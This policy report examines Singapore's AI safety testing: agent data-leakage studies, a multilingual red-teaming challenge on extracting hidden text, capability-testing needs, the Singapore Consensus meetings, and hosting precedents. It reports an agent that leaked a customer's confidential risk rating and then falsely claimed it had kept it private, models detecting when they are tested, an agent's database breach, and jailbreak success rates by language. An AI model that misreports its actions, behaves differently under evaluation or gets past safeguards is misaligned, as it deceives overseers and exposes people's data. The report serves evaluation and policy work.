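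*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports that no agent was both fully correct and fully safe on every task. In one task, a pushy customer asks about a late laptop and demands confidential details about the supplier. In Singapore's runs, two agents handled the delivery query correctly every time but broke at least one confidentiality rule every time. In a refund task, an agent noted that it must not reveal a customer's internal risk rating, then sent it to the customer and reported that it had kept the rating private.

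On the six tasks that Singapore designed, the best agent was fully correct and safe in 58% of runs on Singapore's system but only 35% on South Korea's. The agent, criteria and AI grader were the same, but the systems differed in their tools, how the agent talked to a simulated user and how long it could keep working. If two friendly institutes that planned a test together can differ by 23 percentage points, governments would need much stricter protocols before they let a legal duty depend on a score.

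The study's results for automated grading were more encouraging. The grader agreed with people on 99.3% of the criteria they checked in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in South Korea's. The institutes had broken each task into 5 to 15 narrow questions, such as whether any email contained an API key (a password that software uses). These left less room for interpretation than a broad question such as whether the agent disclosed sensitive information. The marking may also have been easier than in the joint exercises because the study did not compare languages.

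The grader still misjudged one agent that was supposed to summarise a list of software problems and remove the secrets in them. The agent read only the titles, so it never saw the secrets, and the grader praised this as a protective measure. The human reviewer said the run had not tested the agent's ability to protect the data.

### The 2026 red-teaming challenge

In January 2026 IMDA brought more than 80 people from 14 Asia-Pacific countries to Singapore to attack seven simulated AI applications. The exercise gave first-hand practice to countries with little testing capacity. Each application contained a hidden text, and an attack succeeded if it extracted that text. Software could check whether the text was correct, so the exercise didn't need an AI grader.

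IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) groups the attacks into four types. The largest gap between languages was in attacks that exploit unusual ways of writing a request, which succeeded 22% of the time in English and 53% in the regional languages. Attacks that relied on social or cultural pressure succeeded more often in English (38%) than in the regional languages (26%). Vietnamese contestants found that prompts that had worked in their own language were less effective on applications in Malay and other languages. Developers therefore cannot assume that testing in one neglected language covers the rest.

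The percentages are rough. Contestants attacked the same seven applications in English and in their own language, so practice may have helped with whichever language came second. Some of the applications were also deliberately weak, and both models belong to the Gemma family. The challenge is good evidence that safeguards vary by language, but it doesn't show much about how well frontier models would resist the same people.

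Language tests can help assess severe risks. Suppose a model could give useful help with a biological weapon, and refused to do so in English but not in Khmer. Assessing the risk would require both a British test of the model's ability, to show how bad the harm could be, and a Singaporean test of its safeguards, to show how easily someone could get the help.

### What does a dangerous-capability assessment need?

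Testers need access to the model, preferably before its release, while the developer can still fix a problem or delay the launch. They also need a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, since refusals would hide what the model can do.

They then need staff skilled in elicitation, which means bringing out a model's full ability. These staff give the model suitable tools, enough time and clear instructions, then read the logs to find out why it failed. In the network's cyber tests, the logs showed signs of a fault in the practice computer in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. The tasks were still solvable, but a careless tester could have mistaken some of these failures for a lack of ability.

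The number of attempts also matters, because a single run can miss something a model is able to do. One model solved 45 of the 79 easier puzzles on some attempts and failed them on others. An agent that succeeds in 5% of attempts will probably fail a single run but has about a 40% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. Singapore's two multilingual exercises relied mostly on single runs, which is reasonable for studying methods but not for ruling out a dangerous ability that appears only rarely. The study with South Korea used ten runs per task.

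To assess cyberattack capabilities, testers also need a cyber range, a closed network that imitates the systems of a company or power plant. Puzzles test skills separately, but on a range testers can see whether an agent can break in, move between machines and reach its target without their help. The closed network also contains any damage.

Biological testing needs different people, scientists with laboratory experience, to write questions whose answers are not online, judge whether a model's advice would work, and perhaps compare how novices perform with and without the model. The questions, the results and any unreleased model could be dangerous if they leaked, so the work also needs secure rooms and computers, and vetted staff.

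Developers can run a model on their own machines and give testers remote access, which reduces the computing power Singapore needs. For an open-weight model, which anyone can download, the testers need their own chips. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte of memory at one byte per parameter. An Nvidia H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so 16 of the 320 in Singapore's national supercomputer could run one copy with some memory to spare.

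### How does Singapore compare with the UK?

| Need | Singapore AISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Access before release | No completed test published | Developers share new models with it |
| Cyber testing | No published assessment; no listed role in the network's cyber tests | Led the network's cyber tests |
| Biology | No published assessment | Publishes findings on biology and chemistry |
| Secure facilities | Unpublished | Works with national security agencies |
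| Computing power | Own share unpublished; the national ASPIRE 2A+ has 320 H100 chips | The national Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia chips |
| Elicitation | Its own system for testing agents; ten runs per task in the Korean study | Inspect, a testing toolkit that South Korea also uses, and its own statistical methods |
| Red teaming by outsiders | More than 80 people, 2 models | 1.8 million attempts, 22 models |
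| Multilingual testing | Led both joint exercises | Took part |
| Money | No separate budget on its website | £100 million at the start |

The British government put £100 million into the task force that became UK AISI in 2023. In the description of itself on its website, the Singapore AI Safety Institute gives no headcount, and the only funding it mentions is the S$50 million grant for the whole Digital Trust Centre. UK AISI probably has much more money, but these figures don't show how much more.

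UK AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report (December 2025) covers cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and models' ability to act on their own. Singapore has no published equivalent. Public testing also differs in scale. In a month-long 2025 contest run by Gray Swan and UK AISI, outsiders made 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models and succeeded about 62,000 times (Gray Swan, 2025). Singapore's challenge lasted three hours, although it covered languages that such a contest could easily miss.

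ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* quotes the view that the technical, scientific and national security expertise for this work is "uniquely held" by bodies like the British and American institutes and the agencies they work with. That is probably too strong, since other countries also have skilled hackers and biologists. But it suggests why a developer would go to London or Washington first.

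### Can Singapore get access to frontier models?

Singapore has been trying to get access to frontier models since at least June 2026, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed that it could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human help. IMDA and Microsoft signed a partnership memorandum on 12 June in which they agreed to "explore ways to access" frontier models for testing, which is weaker than a promise of access (The Straits Times, *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*, 2026). According to TechNode Global, the partnership covers joint research, information sharing and a policy framework for "trusted access" to frontier models. The framework could matter most, if it settles who may test a model and under what conditions.

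In October K Shanmugam, the coordinating minister for national security, met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and others, and asked them for help more directly. He said Singapore's main request was for transparency, so that governments know in real time what has happened. He also asked for early warning of incidents. AsiaOne's *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning* (2026) reported that the request followed an OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian health database.

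Early warning would help Singapore defend its hospitals and power stations, but it would not let Singapore test anything. The company would still decide what counted as an incident and what to say about it. Shanmugam also compared advanced AI cyber tools to powerful weapons and argued for care over who gets them. That argument is sensible but awkward for Singapore, because under strict controls its own testers would have to persuade someone else to give them access.

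The next day, Anthropic signed a memorandum with MDDI and agreed to hold technical exchanges on evaluating its models for safety and security (Koh, 2026, *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*). This is the clearest link so far between Singapore and a developer's own safety evaluations. The exchanges could lead to testing before release, but the two sides might also just compare methods while Anthropic does the testing. Young and Yeo (2026) reported in *Anthropic works to bring frontier AI models ‘on soil’ in Singapore* that the company was also working to host its models in the country but had no plans yet for a research operation there. Local hosting would help agencies that must keep their data in Singapore, but it would not in itself give testers a version of the models without safeguards.

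The US government can also limit access. In June 2026 it allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to more than 100 "trusted" American companies and institutions, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). The US also asked developers not to share new models with UK AISI before release, but reversed the request by October, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* (2026). If Washington can interrupt testing by a close ally with years of experience, a memorandum with a company does little to secure Singapore's access.

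### What does Singapore lack, and what has it chosen not to do?

Singapore most clearly lacks reliable access to models before release, and it cannot get this by spending more. It may also lack secure facilities for its institute, biologists who know how to test AI, and enough specialists in elicitation. These are harder to judge because the government may have people and laboratories it doesn't discuss in public.

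But some of the gap comes from what Singapore has chosen to study. Besides its work on languages and agents, the Singapore AISI studies social effects such as emotional dependence on AI. It has worked with Japan on translating local safety tests and with Canada on whether AI graders are consistent across languages. Its stated priorities do not include cyberattacks or biological weapons.

Lack of access cannot fully explain this. Singapore can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission, and ASPIRE 2A+ is big enough to run a large one. The network's cyber tests used open models and public puzzles, and Kenya helped to analyse the results, so taking part did not require a large national laboratory. Singapore could have published a modest cyber assessment by now if it had made this a priority.

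Singapore has good reasons for its choice. Few large institutes would test models in Malay or Khmer without a partner like Singapore, while another small team repeating British cyber tests might add little. Data leaks are a more immediate problem for the banks and hospitals that use AI in Singapore. A government that publishes detailed tests of dangerous abilities also has to be careful not to teach people how to use those abilities.

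Specialising becomes a weakness if Singapore wants to test models for an international agreement, since the agreement would probably focus on the most severe risks. Singapore would then depend on British or American results for evidence on those risks. It could cheaply reduce this dependence by repeating one of UK AISI's cyber assessments on an open model, using a separately built system as in the study with South Korea, and both institutes would learn from any difference in the results.

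### Could defence and biosecurity laboratories help?

Singapore has relevant expertise outside its AI institute. DSO National Laboratories, the country's main defence research organisation, works on cybersecurity and on defence against chemical and biological weapons, and its chemists analyse samples for the body that oversees the chemical weapons ban. Duke-NUS Medical School studies dangerous viruses in a high-containment laboratory. The Singapore University of Technology and Design has a working model of a water treatment plant that researchers use to study cyberattacks on infrastructure.

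The Cyber Security Agency is another possible source. Its National Cybersecurity Command Centre looks for vulnerabilities, detects attackers and coordinates responses. The government announced plans to strengthen it in October 2026. People who investigate real intrusions could help design a realistic test and judge whether an agent's attack would work outside the laboratory.

None of these people would automatically be good at testing AI. A virologist can tell whether a protocol is sound but may not know how to get the best answer from a model, and an AI researcher may not notice that a fluent answer would fail in a laboratory. The government would need to put them on the same team and probably keep them together for several assessments.

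Secrecy would be a harder problem. A defence laboratory can protect an unreleased model and hazardous results, but outsiders may be unable to check its work, and some developers and foreign governments may not want to give it a model. UK AISI has worked with security agencies while publishing some of its findings. The Singapore AISI could similarly run the assessment and publish the methods and general results, while DSO's scientists write the sensitive questions and keep the answers secret.

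## What has come of Singapore's meetings of US and Chinese AI researchers?

Singapore's two meetings have produced two agreed lists of research priorities and a shared guide to managing AI agents. More Chinese organisations took part in the second meeting than in the first. There is little public evidence that the meetings have led to joint American and Chinese research, new funding, or changes in what governments and companies do.

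### The April 2025 conference

The first meeting took place on 26 April 2025, while Singapore was hosting the International Conference on Learning Representations. The conference had some 8,500 participants, according to *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI* (Teo, 2025). Many of the researchers the government wanted were therefore probably already in the city.

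*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 100 participants from 11 countries. It lists the contributors' employers but gives no breakdown by country. About 15 of the roughly 110 people named worked for Chinese institutions, eight of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft were represented, but no Chinese AI developer was.

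Officials came from Singapore, Britain, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the EU's AI Office. The only American official listed worked for New York City's technology office, and nobody listed came from a Chinese ministry. All the contributors took part in a personal capacity. Euronews (2025) made the meeting sound more official than it was by reporting that "leaders" from 11 countries, including the United States and China, attended.

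A committee of eight wrote the first draft: three professors from American universities, two from Tsinghua, two from the Canadian institute Mila and one from Nanyang Technological University. They drew on the International AI Safety Report, a scientific survey backed by 33 governments, and on the research agendas of bodies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and NIST. All the participants could comment on the draft, in writing and in person, and the writers revised it several times to keep what most participants accepted. Two of the five writing coordinators worked for IMDA, including Lee Wan Sie, who now runs the AI Verify Foundation.

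### What did the researchers agree on?

The 2025 edition divides technical safety research into three areas. Risk assessment measures how likely and severe a harm could be. Development covers specifying what a system should do, building it and checking that it meets the specification. Control covers what happens after deployment, including monitoring systems, shutting them down and tracing models as they spread.

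If an AI agent can read a hospital's patient records, researchers working on risk assessment might measure how much it would help a thief steal them. Those working on development might train the agent to ignore hidden instructions from the thief, and those working on control might build a monitor that stops it from sending records outside the hospital.

Both editions also state that current tests are not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. American and Chinese scientists put their names to both, agreeing on a limitation that matters for any treaty that would rely on such tests.

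### Can rivals share safety research?

Song and colleagues argue that rivals can share some safety research out of self-interest. An AI accident or attack in one country can hurt people in another and turn the public against the technology everywhere, and sharing some safety knowledge gives away little competitive advantage. Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but share information about safety. AI rivals might similarly share reports of serious incidents, thresholds for unacceptable risk, and some methods of evaluation and verification.

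The argument works well for incident reports. If a Chinese laboratory found that an agent had escaped its test environment through a flaw in widely used software, it would lose little by warning American laboratories, because it would not have to explain how it had trained the agent. The American laboratories could then fix the flaw before their own agents found it.

It works less well for research that makes AI systems more reliable. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, write that worries about reliability and security are a leading obstacle to adopting agents. If so, a company that solved the problem would gain a large commercial advantage and have good reason to keep its methods secret. Some evaluation methods are also sensitive, as Song and colleagues acknowledge, because a better way to draw out a model's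 dangerous abilities could help someone use them.

The aviation comparison also leaves out regulators. Aircraft makers share safety information in an industry where governments investigate crashes and can ground planes, but AI developers have much weaker reasons to admit their failures.

### The May 2026 exchange

IMDA organised the second meeting on 18 and 19 May 2026, with more than 100 participants from 13 countries. Roy Choudhury (2026), in *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms*, reports that the meeting had support from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that called in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful models, and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety. Staff from both groups also helped write the new edition.

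The biggest change was that Chinese companies took part. The steering committee grew from eight people to 14, five of them from Chinese institutions and four from American ones. About 22 of the roughly 120 people named in the report worked for Chinese institutions.

| Participants | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft |
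| Chinese companies | None | Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei, RealAI |
| American research bodies (examples) | MIT, Berkeley, Stanford, RAND | Berkeley, Harvard, Brookings, Center for AI Safety |
| Chinese research bodies (examples) | Tsinghua, Shanghai AI Laboratory, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Tsinghua, Shanghai AI Laboratory, Fudan, Zhejiang |
| US government | One New York City official | None listed |
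| Chinese government | None listed | Two researchers from an institute under the industry ministry |

That institute is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which writes guidance on AI agents for Chinese companies. Its researchers, though not diplomats, are the closest either meeting came to official Chinese participation. Neither list includes anyone from a US federal agency, though Elham Tabassi, who had led work on NIST's AI framework, took part in 2026 as a Brookings researcher.

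### What changed in the 2026 edition?

Bengio and colleagues added a fourth area, societal resilience, because incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. In 2025, resilience had been a short section within the area on control. It now includes work such as patching critical software faster and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

They also described more immediate dangers. Several developers could no longer rule out a high risk that their models would help someone make a biological weapon. Open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove, were only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. The contributors wrote that a major biological attack using AI "may be possible within months or years".

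Testing had become harder too, because some models can tell when they are being tested. The testing group Apollo Research saw one Claude model do this so often that it decided its tests could not provide reliable evidence of whether the model behaves as its developers intend.

The companion report on agents is the more practical half of the 2026 work. It sets out ten principles, such as keeping records of what an agent does and making sure a person can stop it. For each principle, Bengio and colleagues compare different governments' guidance and give examples of company practice.

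The first principle is to give an agent only the access its task requires. IMDA recommends this in its agentic framework, NIST has suggested graded levels of trust, and China's industry ministry tells companies not to give agents administrator rights. OpenAI, Anthropic, Huawei and DeepSeek all recommend or use isolated environments for agents. Chinese and American engineers could probably agree on most of the details.

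Governments that agree on a principle may still put it into practice in very different ways. Officials in both China and the United States want AI agents to be identifiable, but they may not agree that a government should keep a list of them. China's internet regulator has called for a central platform that records each agent's developer, abilities and compliance certificates, while the American work described in the companion report concentrates on technical standards.

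The companion report also leaves out one of the hardest problems, which is agents that work exactly as built and effectively pursue the wrong goals. It deals instead with agents that malfunction or that people attack or misuse.

### What do the two editions say about verification?

Both editions define verification in the engineering sense, as checking that an AI system meets its specification. They give much less space to verifying compliance with treaties.

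Song and colleagues (2025) briefly suggest that mechanisms built into AI chips could help to check compliance with international agreements. Bengio and colleagues explain the idea more fully. A chip could produce a trustworthy record of who ran what, where and on what scale, which another government could check without seeing the model itself. For example, if a state had promised to keep training runs below a certain size, its chips could report how much computing each run used.

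The 2026 authors present this as a subject for research, and much of the engineering remains to be done. It also depends on hardware that both sides trust. China would want proof that an American-designed chip had no hidden functions, and the United States would want to know that China had no undeclared chips. Another obstacle, according to Bengio and colleagues, is that developers use their most capable models internally before outsiders know much about them. The authors exclude AI policy research and do not say who should do the checking.

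The 2025 edition had a section on metrology, the science of measurement, which called for more precise and repeatable AI tests. The 2026 edition still calls for reproducible benchmarks but has no metrology section. That is a pity, because governments that disagreed about a test result would need this kind of research.

### Have the meetings had any effect?

The clearest result of the first meeting is that a second one followed. Concordia AI, Safe AI Forum and the Singapore AI Safety Hub also held a follow-up workshop in Singapore with IMDA's support. Its event page, titled *Singapore Consensus on AI Safety Priorities*, showed 38 people planning to attend. Singapore announced its tester accreditation programme during the week of the 2026 exchange, and the AI Verify Foundation lists a discussion paper on legal responsibility for AI agents. Both are useful, but they are Singapore's own projects.

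Neither meeting seems to have led to a joint American and Chinese research project. The companion report cites one example of cooperation between companies, a set of rules that Alibaba wrote with the American firms Cisco and Okta for what agents may do on a user's behalf. But the companies published drafts in 2025, before any Chinese company had joined the exchange. None of the joint tests that the Singapore AISI has published included a Chinese laboratory.

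The evidence that the meetings affected funding is no stronger. In June 2026 Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, the British research agency ARIA and others announced an investment in research on multi-agent safety. Both editions recommend such research, and all three organisations had people at the 2025 conference. Given the timing, the meetings may have contributed, but the companion report lists the announcement only as a reference, and these funders were already interested in AI safety. Bengio and colleagues found that, overall, spending on AI capabilities was still outpacing safety efforts.

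They also said that researchers had known for years how to mitigate some of the past year's prominent incidents, but that market incentives had not been enough to make companies act. Many of the good practices in the companion report come from documents that companies had published before the exchange, so they are not evidence that the exchange changed anyone's behaviour.

No American or Chinese government document seems to credit the Consensus with a policy. Much of the praise for it comes from Singapore, including a post on the OECD's website, *Strengthening global AI Safety*, which expresses pride that Singapore hosted the conference. Singapore's ministers keep returning to the same themes. In September 2026, Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, said countries could find common ground on evaluation and incident reporting (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards,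 incident reporting*).

That month the American and Chinese governments proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, as Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Scientists from both countries had recommended shared incident reporting at a meeting in Singapore 17 months earlier. They may have helped make the idea familiar, but two governments worried about cyberattacks could easily have thought of it themselves.

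### Are such meetings worth holding?

The case for the meetings is that governments need experts who already understand each other when they decide to negotiate, and personal contacts are hard to create in a crisis. Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who served on both committees, has chaired an expert committee on AI governance for the Chinese government, so ideas from Singapore have at least one route to Beijing. The effects may take years to appear and leave few traces. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War began meeting at the Pugwash conferences in 1957, six years before the first major nuclear test ban, and it is still hard to say how much the conferences contributed to the ban.

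But researchers cannot commit their governments to anything. Max Tegmark, who served on both committees, told Euronews that the Paris AI summit of February 2025 had "left a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety". The disagreement in Paris was among governments, though, and a meeting of scientists could not settle it. In the summer of 2026, soon after the second exchange, Brookings published a briefing titled *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

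Agreeing on research priorities also didn't require anyone who contributed to the Consensus to pay for a project, share a model or delay a product. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the contributors do not all agree on how to rank the priorities, and ranking them would force a choice about money. People who attend a conference on AI safety also tend to think already that the subject is important, so they will agree with each other more than the field as a whole would.

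The meetings are still worth their modest cost, and the arrival of Chinese companies is a gain. But a third edition of the list would add less than a small joint experiment. An American and a Chinese laboratory could run the same safety test on the same open-weight model, with Singapore supplying the tasks and comparing the results, much as its institute did with South Korea's. Neither side would have to reveal a secret model, and choosing a harmless subject, such as whether an agent protects office data, would avoid most of the security concerns.

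## What does Singapore's record of hosting rivals and technical bodies show?

Rival governments trust Singapore to host their meetings, chair negotiations and house technical bodies, but none of this work has required it to judge whether a great power was keeping its promises.

### The Xi–Ma and Trump–Kim summits

On 7 November 2015, Xi Jinping of China and Ma Ying-jeou of Taiwan held the first meeting between leaders of the two sides since the civil war split them in 1949. Both sides had asked Singapore to help arrange it. In *MFA Spokesman's Comments in response to media queries on the announcement* (2015), Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the country a "close and longstanding friend" of both. Singapore had also hosted unofficial talks between the two sides in 1993, and Xi was already coming for a state visit, as NDTV reported.

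Singapore hosted the 2015 meeting between Xi Jinping and Ma Ying-jeou, but Beijing and Taipei controlled its content. The leaders called each other "mister" to avoid the title "president", and talked in private for about 50 minutes, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Leaders of China and Taiwan hold historic first meeting* (2015). They signed nothing. The main practical result was a hotline, according to a Sunday Times article reposted in ifonlysingaporeans' *Historic meeting for Xi Jinping and Ma Ying-jeou in Singapore* (2015). Beijing cut off official contact in June 2016, a month after Tsai Ing-wen succeeded Ma, and the hotline went silent.

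Hosting the meeting between Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un on 12 June 2018 was a much bigger job. Arab News attributed the choice of Singapore to its warm ties with the United States and North Korea and its reputation for strict order. Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2018) said the government spent about S$16.3 million, mostly on security. The Jakarta Post (2018) reported that Singapore deployed thousands of police and also paid for the North Korean delegation, including Kim's luxury hotel. Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong called the expense "a cost we are willing to pay", according to VOA.

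Kim committed to work towards denuclearisation, but the joint statement included no timetable or provision for inspections. North Korea returned 55 boxes of remains from the Korean War that July. The next summit, in Hanoi in February 2019, ended without a deal, and North Korea was testing missiles again within months. The failure did little harm to Singapore's reputation, because Singapore had never vouched for Kim's promises.

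### The Shangri-La Dialogue

Defence ministers come to Singapore every year for the Shangri-La Dialogue, which the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, has run since 2002. They give speeches and hold private meetings. Beijing Review's *Signals from the Shangri-La Dialogue* (2026) describes it as a forum where China-US relations attract outsized attention.

| Year | US defence chief | Senior Chinese military delegate | Did the two defence chiefs meet there? |
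|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Patrick Shanahan (acting) | Wei Fenghe, defence minister | Yes |
| 2020–21 | – | – | No dialogue, because of the pandemic |
| 2022 | Lloyd Austin | Wei Fenghe, defence minister | Yes |
| 2023 | Lloyd Austin | Li Shangfu, defence minister | They only shook hands |
| 2024 | Lloyd Austin | Dong Jun, defence minister | Yes |
| 2025 | Pete Hegseth | Hu Gangfeng, a vice-president of China's National Defence University | No |
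| 2026 | Pete Hegseth | Meng Xiangqing, a professor at the same university | No |

In 2023 the United States asked for a meeting and China refused, citing American sanctions on Li. China has since lowered the rank of its delegation. Austin Globe's *China reduces its footprint at Shangri-La Dialogue* (2026) suggests that Chinese ministers may be unwilling or not allowed to come, after the downfall of two former defence ministers who had attended. Hegseth and Dong met in Kuala Lumpur in autumn 2025, so the two governments could talk without Singapore when they wanted to.

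The dialogue makes a meeting easy to arrange, since both ministers may be in the same hotel anyway, but neither has to attend. That is tolerable for a forum, whereas a treaty's inspectors would be of little use if a government could refuse inspections in years when it had something to hide.

### INTERPOL's innovation complex

INTERPOL, the international police organisation, opened its Global Complex for Innovation in Singapore in 2015. According to *The INTERPOL Global Complex for Innovation in Singapore*, a memoir by a former official at the complex (Herko, 2023), INTERPOL had run short of space at its headquarters in Lyon and failed to raise money to expand there. Singapore offered to pay for a building. INTERPOL (2010) recorded in its resolution approving the project that it would pay no rent for the life of the building and that members' compulsory dues would not rise.

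| | INTERPOL's complex | ReCAAP's information centre |
|---|---|---|
| Members | INTERPOL's, nearly every country | 21 states have joined; the US ordered its withdrawal in January 2026 |
| Main work | Cybercrime, digital forensics, training, round-the-clock support to police | Collecting and sharing reports of piracy and robbery at sea |
| Money | Singapore funded the building; INTERPOL and companies helped to equip it | Voluntary contributions, about three-quarters of them from Singapore |
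| Privileges | Protected premises; immunity from most lawsuits over official acts | Whatever its functions require, under an agreement with Singapore |
| Notable absentees | None specific to the complex | Indonesia and Malaysia |

The *International Organisations (Immunities and Privileges) (ICPO-INTERPOL) Order 2012* (Singapore Statutes Online, 2012) gives INTERPOL's premises in Singapore the same protection as a foreign envoy's premises, and Singaporean officials may enter only with INTERPOL's consent. INTERPOL's secretary general must waive a person's immunity if it impedes justice and the waiver would not harm the organisation. Singapore citizens and permanent residents who serve as delegates, outside experts or directors do not get the immunities that their foreign colleagues have. An international AI laboratory would want similar protection for any unreleased models it held, and might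 want its Singaporean experts to have immunities too.

INTERPOL and Singapore had difficulty agreeing on such terms. Herko recalls that they read their headquarters agreement differently, that INTERPOL's standards would have required changes to Singaporean law, and that a few issues remained unsolved. Singapore's initial funding did not cover INTERPOL's requirements for the building, so INTERPOL added some of its own money and dropped some features.

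Outside funding also caused problems. The football federation FIFA had promised INTERPOL €20 million over ten years for work against match-fixing, and the programme occupied almost a whole floor of the complex. INTERPOL suspended the deal two months after the official opening, when FIFA came under investigation for corruption, and several staff lost their jobs. A testing body that relied on funding from AI companies would run a similar risk.

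INTERPOL's complex in Singapore does useful work. INTERPOL's cybercrime directorate coordinated an operation in 2025 that led to 32 arrests and the seizure of 41 servers, according to *Interpol Global Complex for Innovation's (IGCI) 10th Anniversary Event* (Ngiam, 2025). But the complex never became the second headquarters its founders imagined. It had more than 140 staff in June 2025 (INTERPOL, 2025), while INTERPOL as a whole has nearly 1,000 posts, and France has promised €61.2 million to expand the headquarters in Lyon (INTERPOL, 2026). The building brought Singapore a share of INTERPOL's technical work, but control of the organization stayed in Lyon.

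### ReCAAP's information centre

ReCAAP is a treaty on fighting piracy and armed robbery at sea in Asia. It is closer than INTERPOL's complex to what an AI treaty might need, because the treaty itself set up a technical centre in Singapore. The *2004 Regional Cooperation Agreement on Combating Piracy and Armed Robbery against Ships* (Centre for International Law, 2004) gives each member one seat on a council that decides by consensus. The centre gathers reports, publishes statistics and warns members of imminent threats, but it may not release a member's information without that member's consent. Members settle disputes by negotiation.

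Each member names a contact office that checks incidents and reports them to the centre, ReCAAP ISC, which says these offices supplied 98% of the reports in 2025. The centre's staff then grade each incident by its violence, the harm to the crew and the financial loss. Because the reports concern what robbers did, governments have fairly little reason to lie. Under an AI treaty, a government might itself be the suspect, and a centre that depended on its reports could miss the violations that mattered.

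Singapore gave S$2.2 million of the S$2.9 million that members contributed to the centre in the 2025 financial year, while China gave about S$66,000, according to ReCAAP ISC's *The 20th Governing Council Meeting of the ReCAAP Information Sharing Centre* (2026). China, India, Japan, South Korea, the Philippines and Thailand all second staff to the centre, and its executive director comes from the Indian Coast Guard. This mix of staff should reassure members that Singapore does not run the centre alone. The hosting agreement expires on 31 March 2027, according to the Singapore Ministry of Transport's *Singapore to Host the Regional Cooperation Agreement on Combating Piracy* (2022), but the council has already endorsed a work plan that runs to 2036.

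Indonesia and Malaysia, Singapore's closest neighbours, signed the agreement in 2004 but never completed the steps to join, at least partly because of the centre's location. In a leaked American diplomatic cable, WikiLeaks' *08SINGAPORE1241* (2008), an official named Ito tells US diplomats that the two countries' unhappiness over a centre in Singapore led to a "shaky start". This is one person's account, but it is a reason not to assume that everyone finds Singapore neutral. Even if distant powers see it as a convenient host, its neighbours may see it as a competitor.

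Their absence matters because most of the robberies happen in the straits that the three countries share. The straits averaged 13 incidents a month from January to July 2025 and fewer than three a month for the rest of the year, after Indonesian police arrested suspects. *Armed robberies against ships in Asia plunges 64% in first half* (Mujibah, 2026) reports that the fall continued into 2026, with the centre counting 35 incidents across Asia in the first half of the year, down from 96 a year earlier. The centre can count robberies and share warnings, but the best results came from Indonesia, which is outside the agreement. Indonesia cooperates with the centre informally, which partly makes up for its absence.

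The United States joined in 2014 and paid only about US$50,000 a year, according to NDTV's *What The US Exit From A Piracy-Fighting Pact Means For Asia*. On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered its withdrawal from the centre and 65 other bodies, in a memorandum published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). The memorandum contains no complaint about Singapore or the centre. Singapore's good service as host evidently did not protect the centre from a broad change in American policy. Any member can leave the treaty on 180 days' notice.

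### Chairing UN negotiations

Singaporean diplomats have chaired three major UN negotiations. A chair has more influence than a host because the chair decides which compromise to put in the draft and when to end the talks. The states still decide whether to accept the draft.

**The law of the sea.** Tommy Koh became president of the UN conference on the law of the sea in 1981, after his Sri Lankan predecessor died. He had already led the conference's talks on how much seabed miners should pay. Rich and poor countries disagreed about how profitable mining would be, so Koh's group compared the proposals using a computer model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which meant delegates could argue about the same numbers. As president, Koh delayed the voting to allow time for compromise and persuaded most delegations to drop their amendments. The conference adopted the convention in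 April 1982 by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it because of the mining rules and still has not joined.

**The high-seas biodiversity treaty.** From 2018, Rena Lee chaired the talks on protecting marine life beyond national waters. She wrote successive drafts and moved the hardest disputes, such as how to share the profits from marine genetic material, into small closed meetings. In March 2023 she kept delegates working through two nights until they agreed on a text, then refused to reopen its substance while lawyers corrected the wording. States adopted the treaty by consensus that June, though Russia dissociated itself from the decision. The treaty took effect in January 2026.

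**Cybersecurity.** Burhan Gafoor chaired a UN working group on state behaviour in cyberspace from 2021 to 2025, during which Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia wanted a new treaty, while the United States and its allies preferred to apply existing law. Gafoor sought agreement on a progress report each year so that a later dispute could not undo everything. One early result was a directory of officials whom governments can contact during a cyber incident. In July 2025 he won consensus on a permanent UN forum, partly by leaving out a proposed group on international law. The forum can discuss the rules but cannot rule that a state has broken them.

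Koh's use of the model is the most promising precedent for AI. Singapore could give negotiators a test that both sides can run and inspect, so that neither has to trust Singapore's conclusions. Gafoor's success is a less clear precedent, because a chair who needs everyone's consent may have to remove the provisions that would make an agreement enforceable.

### Has Singapore ever judged a great power's compliance?

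No agreement seems to have given the Singapore government this task. Its record rests on other kinds of trust. Leaders who meet in Singapore need to believe that it will keep them safe and their talks private. Delegates need a chair who understands the text and treats them fairly, but they can still reject the result. Members of a technical body need competent staff, reliable funding and protection for their data. A judge needs the losing side to be willing to accept the finding, which is harder to win.

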